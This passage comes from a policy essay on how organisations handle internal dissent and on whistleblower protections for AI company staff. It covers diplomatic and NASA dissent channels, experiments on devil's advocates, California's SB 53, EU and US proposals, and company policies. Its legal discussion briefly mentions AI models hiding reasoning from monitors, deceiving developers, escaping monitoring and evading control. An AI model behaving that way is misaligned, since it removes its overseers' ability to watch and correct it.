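An early case gave diplomats good reason to hesitate before using the channel. *Dissent in the Foreign Service* (Bird, 1984), an article for the Alicia Patterson Foundation, describes how Thomas Boyatt, who ran the department's Cyprus office, used it in 1974 to protest against Henry Kissinger's Cyprus policy. He lost his post within days, and the reply he received five months later only acknowledged that his message had arrived. His career recovered after Kissinger left, and he became an ambassador, but a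 colleague considering a message in 1975 could not have known that.

Two later messages became famous because they leaked. In June 2016, 51 diplomats urged the Obama administration to use limited military strikes against the Syrian government to force it to negotiate. Secretary of State John Kerry met some of them, but the policy did not change. In January 2017, about 1,000 people signed a message against President Trump's ban on travellers from seven mainly Muslim countries. His press secretary, Sean Spicer, said they should "get with the program or they can go".

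The department's rules protected both groups from reprisal, although one wanted more force abroad and the other opposed a restriction at home, so the symmetry objection is weak here. But a message signed by a thousand people is closer to a petition than to confidential advice, and was unlikely to stay secret. By 2021 diplomats were leaking messages even sooner. The Foreign Service Journal's *AFSA on Dissent* (2021) reports that the press published two messages about the attack on the US Capitol before their signers had submitted them.

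The channel still exists. In March 2025 ten officers used it to oppose the dismantling of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, according to the Foreign Service Journal's *Honoring Excellence and Constructive Dissent* (2026). The diplomats' professional association gave them an award and credits their message with prompting inquiries in Congress, but the government closed the agency that July. State Department (2026) rules on public statements still exempt messages sent through the channel from review.

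Another award winner that year, an officer named Muntean, complained that the channel covers only policy. She told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the department lacks a good way to dissent about how it treats its people. This is a serious gap for anyone who wants to change a role. A diplomat can use the channel to tell the secretary of state that American policy in Syria is wrong, but not to report that her embassy gives visa officers too little time to check applications, which is the kind of problem the release engineer has.

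### NASA after Columbia

NASA's procedure grew out of a second shuttle disaster, 17 years after Challenger. In January 2003 a piece of foam hit the wing of the shuttle Columbia during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the damage, but managers dropped the request. One of the engineers, Rodney Rocha, wrote an email calling the lack of pictures "bordering on irresponsible" but never sent it. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts.

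The board that investigated the Columbia accident recommended an independent technical authority to control safety requirements and decide on every exception. Shuttle managers could then no longer waive a requirement because it threatened their schedule, as one had done before Challenger. NASA eventually created three such authorities, for engineering, safety and crew health. Each has its own chain of command and is funded separately from the projects it checks. An engineer who disagrees with a project manager can therefore appeal to someone whose budget doesn't depend on launching.

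NASA also gave individuals a way to record a *dissenting opinion*, which it now calls a formal dissent. Anyone on a team may ask for one if the issue is important enough to need a decision from higher up. The two sides first write down together the facts they agree on, then each side's position and reasons. Managers at the next level, from both the project and the technical authority, then make a decision, record it and give it to the dissenter, who can appeal as far as NASA's administrator. A project manager may go ahead in the meantime, but must tell higher management that he is doing so at risk.

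That last rule seems a sensible compromise, because it prevents the manager from carrying on quietly without letting the dissenter stop the project by objecting. The joint account is also useful because it makes each side find out what the other believes.

The procedure had a severe test in 2024. Boeing's Starliner capsule took two astronauts to the International Space Station that June, and several of its thrusters failed on the way. Engineers argued for weeks about whether the astronauts could safely return in it. Boeing thought they could, but NASA decided in August to bring the capsule back empty. It landed safely in September, and the astronauts came home in a SpaceX capsule the following March.

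So the doubters prevailed, unlike the engineers who raised concerns before the Challenger and Columbia accidents. But the investigation that NASA published in February 2026 harshly criticised the agency's leadership and decision-making as well as the hardware, and found that arguments over the crew's return had descended into unprofessional conduct. Jared Isaacman, NASA's administrator, said that the wish to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. A formal route for dissent evidently didn't stop managers from wanting a particular answer, or make it pleasant to disagree with them.

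Some staff also worry that the technical authorities will lose their independence. In July 2025 nearly 300 current and former NASA employees published a declaration that they presented as a formal dissent. Among other things, it opposed changing the technical authorities for any reason other than safety. Many of them withheld their names, even though NASA has had a dissent procedure for about 20 years.

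### Experiments on disagreement

An organisation that hears too little dissent could appoint a *devil's advocate*, someone who argues against the group's preferred option whatever their own view. This looks attractive because disagreeing then takes no courage and nobody can take offence.

"Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent" (2001), by Charlan Nemeth, Keith Brown and John Rogers, reports a laboratory experiment that compared sincere dissenters with devil's advocates. Some groups contained a person who sincerely held a minority view. Others contained a devil's advocate, in one of three versions that differed in what the group knew about her own opinion. In one version, the group knew that she agreed with the position she had been told to defend. The researchers counted the solutions that people came up with and judged their quality. Sincere dissent led to more solutions and better ones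 than any version of the devil's advocate.

In the most interesting version, the advocate really held the position she was assigned, yet it seems to have mattered that she was playing a part. A related experiment by Nemeth and colleagues the same year suggested why. People who faced a devil's advocate tended to think of further reasons for the view they already held, perhaps because they felt they had considered the alternative.

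Stefan Schulz-Hardt, Marc Jochims and Dieter Frey (2002) put 201 employees and managers into groups of three and asked each group to make a business decision. In some groups all three people preferred the same option at the start, while in others one disagreed. Some groups also used a devil's advocate. The researchers measured how much each group looked for information that supported the option it already favoured. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than the devil's advocate did.

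In a larger experiment, Schulz-Hardt and four colleagues (2006) asked 135 groups of three to choose the best of four job candidates. Each person got only part of the information, so a group could identify the best candidate only by pooling what its members knew. Groups that agreed on the wrong candidate beforehand hardly ever found the right one. Groups that disagreed did better, even when every member began with a wrong choice, and better still when one member began with the right one. People who disagreed talked more and shared more of what they knew. This is encouraging for dissenters who aren't sure they're right. The release engineer may be wrong to want fifteen days, but arguing about it could still lead to a better schedule.

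Devil's advocates can still be useful. In a 1990 meta-analysis of experiments, Charles Schwenk found that decisions were better with a devil's advocate than with expert advice that nobody challenged. In an experiment with business students, David Schweiger and colleagues (1986) found that groups with a devil's advocate made better recommendations than groups that sought consensus, though the consensus groups were happier with their decisions and with one another. A company with no dissenters might therefore do well to appoint a devil's advocate.

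None of these experiments tested a dissent procedure. Their participants met briefly, had no careers at stake and knew that they were in a study. In a real organisation, a sincere dissenter has to keep working with the same people afterwards. The results support having people voice real disagreement, but they can't show whether a form and a panel are a good way to achieve that.

### Why staff stay silent

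Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin (2003) interviewed 40 employees and found that 85 per cent had at some time felt unable to raise a concern with their bosses. Their most common reason was fear of being seen as troublemakers or complainers. Many also thought speaking up would make no difference. Later surveys by James Detert and colleagues found that employees mentioned futility more often than fear.

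The two reasons call for different remedies. Protection from reprisal helps someone who is afraid, but not someone who expects her manager to listen and then do nothing. She needs to see that an earlier objection changed something, or at least that somebody answered it properly.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has unusually good evidence about its own staff, because it surveyed them repeatedly and had to release an internal study. Its *Response to Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2018) reports that only 45 per cent of employees thought it was safe to speak up at the agency in 1998, compared with 77 per cent in 2015. The 2015 survey had a response rate of 70 per cent, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General. About 62 per cent said they would be willing to use the formal procedures. About 15 per cent would not, and 82 per cent of those, or roughly one employee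 in eight overall, gave fear of bad consequences as the reason.

It is harder to establish how often those consequences occur. A third of the staff thought that filing harmed a person's career, but half said they didn't know, and people who have never filed have little basis for judging. The agency's inspector general found in 2010 that several people had received lower performance ratings just after objecting to a draft, but could not show that the objection was the cause. When the agency surveyed people who had used the procedures, many believed they had suffered for it.

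David Lochbaum, a nuclear engineer then at the Union of Concerned Scientists, obtained an uncensored page of the results for those who had filed differing professional opinions. In *NRC’s Reprisal Study Reveals Safety Agency Has a Chilled Work Environment*, Lochbaum (2018) calculates from the percentages that about nine people answered the first survey and possibly only one answered the second. He concludes that the agency met its own definition of a chilled workplace, which requires only that several employees believe they will suffer for raising concerns. The agency's study concluded only that there was room for improvement. Lochbaum makes the stronger argument about the definition, but nine answers can't show how common reprisals are.

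Expecting reprisals may affect an employee's decision to file a dissent as much as whether reprisals actually happen. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) quotes an earlier report in which the agency accepted that the perception of bad consequences can keep people quiet whether or not those consequences occur. The NRC had a written ban on reprisals throughout these years, but such a ban isn't enough if a third of employees still expected filing to damage a career.

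### The tolerated dissenter

James Thomson, a historian who worked on Asian policy in the Kennedy and Johnson administrations, thought that a government could do worse to dissenters by "domesticating" them than by punishing them. In "How Could Vietnam Happen?" (1968) he described how the Johnson administration did this. George Ball, the under secretary of state, opposed the war, and his colleagues encouraged him to become their devil's advocate on Vietnam. At each escalation they invited him to speak, he did, and the escalation then went ahead. Thomson supposed that Ball felt good because he had fought for what was right, and that the others felt good because they had heard the other side.

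Hirschman used the example in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* to explain what the dissenter loses. Once everyone knows that Ball opposes bombing, they can predict what he will say and discount it in advance. He may also find it harder to resign, because he can tell himself that his objections are part of the process. Thomson noticed a similar temptation in himself and his colleagues and called it the "effectiveness trap". An official keeps quiet to preserve his influence for a more important question, but no later question seems important enough.

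This criticism is hard to answer because it is hard to tell from outside whether a dissenter is respected or merely domesticated. Both kinds speak freely and keep their jobs. The experiments with devil's advocates make the criticism more worrying, since they suggest that hearing dissent can leave people surer of what they already thought. A procedure for dissent can also protect a company from blame. After an accident, the company could point to an objection and its polite reply on file and say that it had considered every view.

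Confidentiality makes this worse, because the official who may have ignored a warning decides who finds out about it. The Foreign Service Journal reports that Antony Blinken, as secretary of state, told senators in 2021 that he factored dissent messages into his thinking and actions. He may well have done. In July that year, about two dozen diplomats used the State Department's dissent channel to warn that Kabul might fall soon after American troops left, and it fell in August. When a congressional committee later demanded the message, the department resisted for months before letting members read it. It argued that diplomats would stop being candid if they expected Congress to read their messages, which is a good reason for secrecy.

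Thomson's criticism shows that being heard is a poor measure of whether a procedure works. The release engineer should ask her company how many objections it received last year and how many of them changed a decision. If it received thirty and changed nothing, the next objection will probably fail too. The criticism doesn't show that Ball should have kept quiet, or that the government would have done better without him. His arguments left a record that later critics of the war could use, and an occasional objection does succeed.

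### Delay and overuse

Procedures also fail when they give dissent more attention than it needs. In June 2025 the Nuclear Innovation Alliance, a think tank that promotes nuclear power, brought together former NRC officials to discuss the agency's culture. *Improving Nuclear Regulatory Commission Organizational Culture* (Lutz and Cole, 2025) reports the officials' complaint that differing opinions could take years to resolve, and that the agency used to give trivial ones as much attention as serious ones. Some filers hadn't wanted to overturn a decision and would have been content to have their view on record.

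The participants still valued the procedure, and one feared what would happen without it. Their view of its drawbacks may be a little one-sided. Between them, they had held five posts as commissioner and four as executive director, but only one as an engineer, so most of them knew dissent mainly from having to deal with other people's objections. Their proposal to settle small matters early is still reasonable, because while three experts spend weeks on a minor objection, they aren't checking reactors.

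However, overuse of dissent procedures seems uncommon. Nuclear News reports that the NRC makes thousands of decisions a year and staff formally dispute about ten at most. Diplomats send about as many dissent messages from a much larger organisation. When so few people use a procedure, its managers should worry more about the objections they never receive than about overuse.

### Designing a procedure

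An organisation should look for people who really disagree and get them a hearing, and should appoint a devil's advocate only if it can't find any. The experiments support this advice fairly well. The surveys support giving staff protection that they believe in, which takes visible examples of people who dissented and did well afterwards. They also support giving staff reasoned answers, because many of those who stay silent expect nobody to listen. The surveys identify what keeps people quiet, but nobody has shown how many more would speak if an organisation removed these obstacles.

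Other features are supported only by argument, although some of the arguments are good. A reviewer from outside the dissenter's chain of command has less reason to defend the original decision. An agreed summary of the objection, which the NRC and NASA both use in some form, stops the decision-maker from answering a weaker version of it. Deadlines that vary with the stakes keep small disputes from growing, provided the dissenter can challenge how serious her concern is rated. Nobody seems to have compared organisations that have these features with similar ones that don't.

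People also disagree about whether an objection should stop the work. Stopping for every objection would let one stubborn person hold up everything, and managers would soon find ways to discourage objections. But if work never stopped, the harm might happen before anyone had answered the objection. NASA's rule, that a manager may proceed but must tell his superiors, suits most cases. A short automatic pause seems better when the harm could not be undone. At Diablo Canyon, a delay of a few days would have cost little if the danger had been immediate, but stopping two reactors for the 14 months of Peck's case would have been very expensive if the agency was right.

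The timing of an objection also matters. The NRC lets staff object to a draft before it becomes the agency's position, when nobody yet has to admit a mistake. AI companies designing their own channels could copy this fairly easily by asking for objections before a training run begins. The release engineer could propose this too. The company probably reviews its release calendar once a year, and it is easier to influence that decision with an objection filed a month before the review than to reverse it with one filed on day four.

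The last feature takes almost no effort. An organisation can publish, at least to its own staff, how many objections it received, how long it took to answer them and how many led to a change, without naming anyone or revealing a secret. The NRC released part of this information in 2025 to justify ending appeals. Similar figures, published every year and including first decisions, would let staff judge whether filing an objection is worth the trouble.

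## Channels and legal protection for AI company staff

A company that creates a dissent procedure can also abolish it, or punish an engineer for using it. Laws can protect an engineer who reports a problem, for instance by letting her sue if she loses her job. They can also require the company to answer her, or even to change the condition of her role that she complained about. If a law only protects her, she may keep her job but still have to work to the same five-day deadline.

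### Dangers that break no law

The United States has no single whistleblower law. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) explains that federal law protects private-sector employees who report particular kinds of wrongdoing, and that most states protect only people who report a breach of the law. This approach suits industries with detailed rules, where an engineer who finds that a reactor's pumps lack the emergency power its licence requires can report a specific breach. But a researcher who finds that a new AI model hides its reasoning from monitors usually has no breach to report, because training such a model is legal.

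There are good reasons to protect only reports of illegality. A judge can decide whether a company broke a rule more easily than whether a model is dangerous, and the company knows in advance what its staff may disclose. But federal civil servants have long been protected when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues say that courts haven't required a catastrophe before an employee may speak. They also say it is unclear whether the law would have protected someone at OpenAI if she had foreseen the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face and warned a government body.

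### The exit agreements and the "right to warn"

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise the company. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* quotes her as saying that even acknowledging the agreement would violate it. Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, although he risked losing nearly $2 million of equity he had already earned. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he was embarrassed by the provision and hadn't known about it. Gizmodo's *How OpenAI Used Equity to Silence Dissent* then reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed documents containing such terms. Altman may not have read every clause, but he is still responsible for what he signed.

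OpenAI released former staff from these promises and said it would not cancel their equity. In July whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial regulator, about the company's other agreements. According to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*, they said the agreements could have led to penalties for workers who raised concerns with federal regulators.

Meanwhile, on 4 June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They pointed out that many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated, so laws about illegal activity didn't help. They asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

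1. The company will not forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by withholding equity or other benefits that people have earned.
2. It will provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with its board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. It will support open criticism, including in public, as long as staff protect trade secrets.
4. It will not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

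All four signers who still worked at OpenAI withheld their names. The fourth principle is the most demanding for companies, though the signers softened it by accepting that people should first use an adequate anonymous process if one exists. They did not say how to tell when a process has failed. If a board carefully considers a warning and rejects it, the company will say the process worked, but the person who gave the warning may well disagree.

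### Who qualifies under California's SB 53

California's SB 53 addresses some of these complaints. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Worker protection regulation in Act on frontier artificial intelligence models*, and applies to *frontier developers*, companies that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), mainly protects any "covered employee", meaning one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include a model causing injury after its developer loses control of it, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

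A covered employee may report what she has reasonable cause to believe is a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a *catastrophic risk*, or a violation of the law's transparency rules. She may report it to California's attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over her, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem, but the law does not list journalists.

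The definition of catastrophic risk is narrow. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than a billion dollars of property damage. The model must also be giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. An employee who foresaw the Hugging Face break-in would have been reporting conduct that the definition covers, but she might have struggled to show that she expected a billion dollars of damage. Sayidali and colleagues criticise the threshold for this reason.

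The transparency rules may be more useful to her. A frontier developer with yearly revenue above 500 million dollars must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company reviews a model's dangers before deploying it or using it extensively in-house. If the company skips a promised review, a covered employee can report this without having to show that the model is dangerous. This gives legal force to the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff's goal of holding companies to their own commitments. It also gives companies a reason to promise less, since a vague framework is hard to violate.

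A safety researcher who tests whether models help people make weapons, or whether they deceive their monitors, almost certainly qualifies. A colleague who studies political bias in chatbots, or who only trains models to be more capable, probably doesn't. Even employees who qualify are protected only when they raise certain kinds of concern. Alexander Turner might have qualified through his research at Google DeepMind, but he objected to the company's military contract, and the statute excludes lawful federal government activity from catastrophic risk.

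The release engineer's software company trains no frontier models, so SB 53 doesn't apply to her. Suppose she moves to an AI company, where she again signs after five days although the full tests take fifteen. If her signature certifies that a model has passed its tests for dangerous abilities, she is responsible for assessing the risk and should qualify for SB 53's protection. If she only starts the release once others have approved it, she probably doesn't qualify, although she might be the first to notice that an approval is missing. She could still report the missing approval if it broke the law, because section 1102.5 of California's labour code protects employees who report violations even if SB 53 doesn't cover them, so her role matters most when she reports a danger that involves no violation.

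Even if she qualifies, she can report the deadline only if she has reasonable cause to believe that it creates a danger of catastrophe or breaks a rule, not merely because it is too short. If the company promised full testing before release in its published framework, the five-day deadline violates the framework and she can report it. If the company promised only "appropriate" testing, she has a complaint about her role that the statute doesn't clearly protect.

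Contractors are worse off because the definition covers only an "employee". An independent contractor whom the company hires to attack its models before release seems to fall outside it, even if she runs the same tests as an employee. The definition doesn't mention former employees either. A court might interpret it broadly, but few people would want to risk their careers on that.

Many staff won't know which group they belong to. The statute requires companies to tell *covered* employees about their rights, by posting a notice or by writing to them every year. *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025), from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises employers to notify all employees. The statute doesn't require this, but it is sensible, since otherwise the company must decide in advance who is covered.

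### What SB 53 gives the person who reports

SB 53 forbids a frontier developer from retaliating against a covered employee for a protected report, or making a contract that prevents one. If she sues, she must show that her report was probably a contributing factor in the company's action against her. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons even without the report. A court can order the company to stop the retaliation while the case continues, and must consider how the retaliation might frighten other staff when deciding whether to do so. If she wins, the court may also make the company pay her legal fees.

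These rules on proof matter because employers rarely admit to retaliating. Sayidali and colleagues report that OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. OpenAI said the dismissal had nothing to do with her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Outsiders can't tell who is right. SB 53 would make a company prove its explanation in a dispute like this, but only if the employee had made a report that the law protects, and a chatbot's danger to children will seldom meet the law's definition of catastrophic risk.

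The larger companies must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel. The company must update the person who made the report every month on its investigation and response. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except anyone a report accuses. Sharing them could prevent what happened before the Challenger launch, when the people with the final say never heard about the engineers' objections. *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* (Luskin, 2025) criticizes the law but counts its protection of internal reporting as a step forward.

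Anonymity may offer little protection in a small team. If only four people ran the test that a report describes, their manager has a one-in-four chance of guessing who wrote it. The monthly update is also weaker than the reasoned decision that dissenters at the American nuclear regulator receive. A company could meet the statute's requirement by telling the reporter every month that it is still investigating and has taken no action.

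### The European Union

The European Commission opened a reporting channel for AI staff in late November 2025. It accepts reports from people with a professional connection to a provider of general-purpose AI models or of certain AI systems, including contractors, shareholders and managers (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). A person's role therefore matters much less than it does in California. Reports go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, and can be anonymous. Investigators can still ask an anonymous reporter to clarify a report, because the two can exchange messages through a secure inbox.

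Job protection comes from the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, not from the tool itself. The directive's protection for people reporting breaches of the AI Act was due to begin on 2 August 2026, according to Creatives Unite's *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act* (2025). The directive also generally requires employers with at least 50 workers to acknowledge an internal report within seven days and give feedback within three months. In some circumstances it protects people who go public, for example when the authorities have failed to act on a report in time or the danger to the public is imminent. Of the directive's provisions, this one comes closest to the fourth principle in the 2024 letter.

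European law still protects only reports of breaches. But the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks, so a company that ignores a danger is more likely to be breaking the law in Europe than in most of the United States. Lawmakers can therefore extend protection either by covering reports of lawful dangers or by making more of the dangers unlawful. The directive probably offers little to a researcher in San Francisco, however, who may be able to send a report to Brussels but is unlikely to get her job back under European law if her American employer fires her.

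### Proposals in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* would protect people throughout the United States who report dangers, even those that break no law. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the bill on 15 May 2025 with five colleagues from both parties. It would cover current and former employees and contractors, whatever their jobs, when they report what they reasonably believe is a violation of federal law, a security lapse that could let someone steal a state-of-the-art AI system, or a failure to respond appropriately to a substantial and specific danger. They could report to regulators, law enforcement, Congress or people inside the company with authority to act.

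Someone who suffers retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor, and could go to a federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, twice her lost pay, and compensation. The company could not make her sign these rights away or force her to take the dispute to private arbitration.

Sayidali and colleagues describe the bill as protecting people who disclose a danger, but the text refers to a *failure to respond* to one. This could cause trouble for a researcher who discovers a danger and tells her manager the same day, because she isn't reporting any failure yet. A court would probably protect her, since it would be absurd to protect only a later report that the manager hadn't responded, but Congress could easily remove the doubt. One advantage of the wording is that staff can report a company for ignoring a serious danger, even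 though the bill doesn't require companies to answer them.

The bill is not law. In June 2026 Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, but it was still pending on 5 November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that lawmakers spent November pressing for export controls in the defence bill, and that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in the midterm elections. If this Congress doesn't pass the whistleblower bill, it will lapse in early January and have to be reintroduced. Because it has sponsors in both parties, the change of majority may not hurt its chances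 much.

Another proposal would protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the jurisdiction of the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency. Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky announced it on 9 October in *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers* (2026). The bill could help someone who knows that an AI company is misleading its customers but, again, reporting wrongdoing is different from reporting danger.

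Congress could also weaken the protections California staff already have, because federal law can override SB 53. In September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that a House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would replace state safety laws for the most capable models with federal rules. Its sponsor had revised the bill by early December, and Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) reports that the new version would not override stronger state laws.

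Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill would have given Kokotajlo the freedom he wanted in 2024 to criticise OpenAI in public after he left. Grassley's federal bill covers former employees, but only when they speak to officials or to the company. He would have needed other grounds to invalidate an agreement that forbade him to talk to journalists.

### What the companies promise

A company can go further than the law requires. OpenAI says that its Raising Concerns Policy forbids retaliation and recognises employees' right to report to government agencies, including the attorney general of California. It has run an anonymous hotline since April 2024. Under the OpenAI (2024) version of the policy, staff had a responsibility to speak up about suspected misconduct. The current version has separate parts on AI safety concerns and on how the company handles them. This is an improvement for a researcher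 who thinks a lawful training run is too dangerous but has no misconduct to report.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the revised policy the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. AIWI, which supports whistleblowers in the industry, had evaluated the earlier version and sent OpenAI its criticisms. The praise partly reflects weak competition, since AIWI has also complained that other AI companies hadn't published their policies. Job applicants can't compare unpublished policies, and AIWI says that many AI employees don't know, understand or trust their own company's policy.

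In the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in force in 2025, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report possible breaches of the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. It also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns in public, which directly addresses the complaint about exit agreements. But the anonymous channel was for breaches of Anthropic's own policy, so it had the same limitation as a law that protects only reports of illegal conduct. An employee who thought the policy itself permitted something dangerous needed another route.

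The main weakness of any such policy is that the company investigates complaints about itself and can rewrite the rules. OpenAI lists agencies where staff may take a concern, but the law already gave them most of those rights. The 2024 letter went beyond existing law by calling for permission to go to the public if everything else failed.

### Outside evaluators

The letter also asked for a route to an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and some organisations of this kind now work inside the companies. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners that regulators place in banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded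 assessments* (November 2026), the company can also redact confidential information from the reports of its four outside assessors and ask the assessors to delay publication.

A worried researcher might prefer to talk to one of these evaluators, who understand the tests, have seen the models, and don't depend on her manager for their careers. But a company that lets evaluators examine its models hasn't necessarily agreed to let its staff bring them complaints. Each of OpenAI's assessors works within an agreed scope, and an employee who volunteers confidential information outside that scope may be breaking her contract. Neither SB 53 nor Grassley's bill helps, because neither lists outside evaluators among the people she may tell.

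Unlike bank examiners, who work for a regulator and have legal powers, METR's staff are at Anthropic because Anthropic agreed to have them. They might hesitate to take up an employee's cause for fear of losing their access, even if nobody had threatened to withdraw it.

The companies could solve most of this by naming the evaluators in their policies on raising concerns and promising not to punish anyone who approaches them. Evaluators could also ask each person they interview about a model whether any objection to it remains unanswered. Answering a question within the agreed scope is part of the employee's job, so nobody would have to come forward as a whistleblower.

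### Secrets, security and mistakes

One reasonable worry for employers is confidentiality, since a company may spend billions of dollars developing methods that a rival could copy from a few pages of notes. William Saunders, who signed the 2024 letter after leaving OpenAI, accepts this. His *My Perspective On "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"* distinguishes trade secrets, which would help another organisation reproduce a system, from other confidential information, such as internal discussions. The release engineer can keep the model's workings secret while disclosing that ten days of tests never ran. The distinction is harder to apply when the evidence of danger is a detailed test result, because the details that would persuade an expert may also interest a competitor.

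Security is a stronger reason for limiting who may receive a report. Instructions for getting a model to help with a biological weapon would be dangerous in a newspaper, whatever the sender's motives. But that danger doesn't justify withholding them from officials who can keep them secure. SB 53 exempts employees' reports from California's public records law, and the attorney general must consider trade secrets and security before passing them on. Companies can also cite security to hide their own poor security, which is presumably why Grassley's bill protects reports of lapses that could let someone steal a model.

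Staff will also make mistakes. A researcher may report an alarming test result to the attorney general without knowing that another team has since fixed the problem, and the company may then spend weeks answering questions. SB 53 and the federal bill protect her anyway if her belief was reasonable. That seems right, because she often can't know whether she is correct until somebody investigates. A good internal channel should prevent many of these mistakes, since a colleague can tell her about the fix within a day.

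A manager might also object that a poor employee could file a report to make himself hard to dismiss. SB 53 allows discipline for unrelated conduct, but clear and convincing evidence is a demanding standard, and a company with careless records could lose a case it deserved to win. That risk seems acceptable because companies of this size have the resources to keep good records, and the alternative is to make employees prove what their managers were thinking.

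### Changing the role itself

None of these rules would give the release engineer more time. SB 53 comes closest. If a large company's published framework promised full testing, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation. The company could extend the deadline in response, but it could also revise the framework to promise less testing, if it published the change and its reasons within 30 days.

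The 2020 law on aircraft certifiers went further, because its ban on conflicting duties regulates the role itself and applies whether or not anyone complains. Lawmakers could likewise forbid AI companies to make the person who certifies a model answerable for its launch date, a rule that would still make sense if the tests changed. Requiring a fixed number of testing days would hardly be practical, since models change so fast that any figure would soon be out of date.

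As a smaller reform, California could amend SB 53 to require companies to tell anyone who reports a concern whether they accept it and, if not, why. From January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised, aggregated information about the employee reports the office has reviewed. The statute doesn't require the yearly report to include how many employee reports led a company to change anything, but the attorney general could ask the companies for that number.
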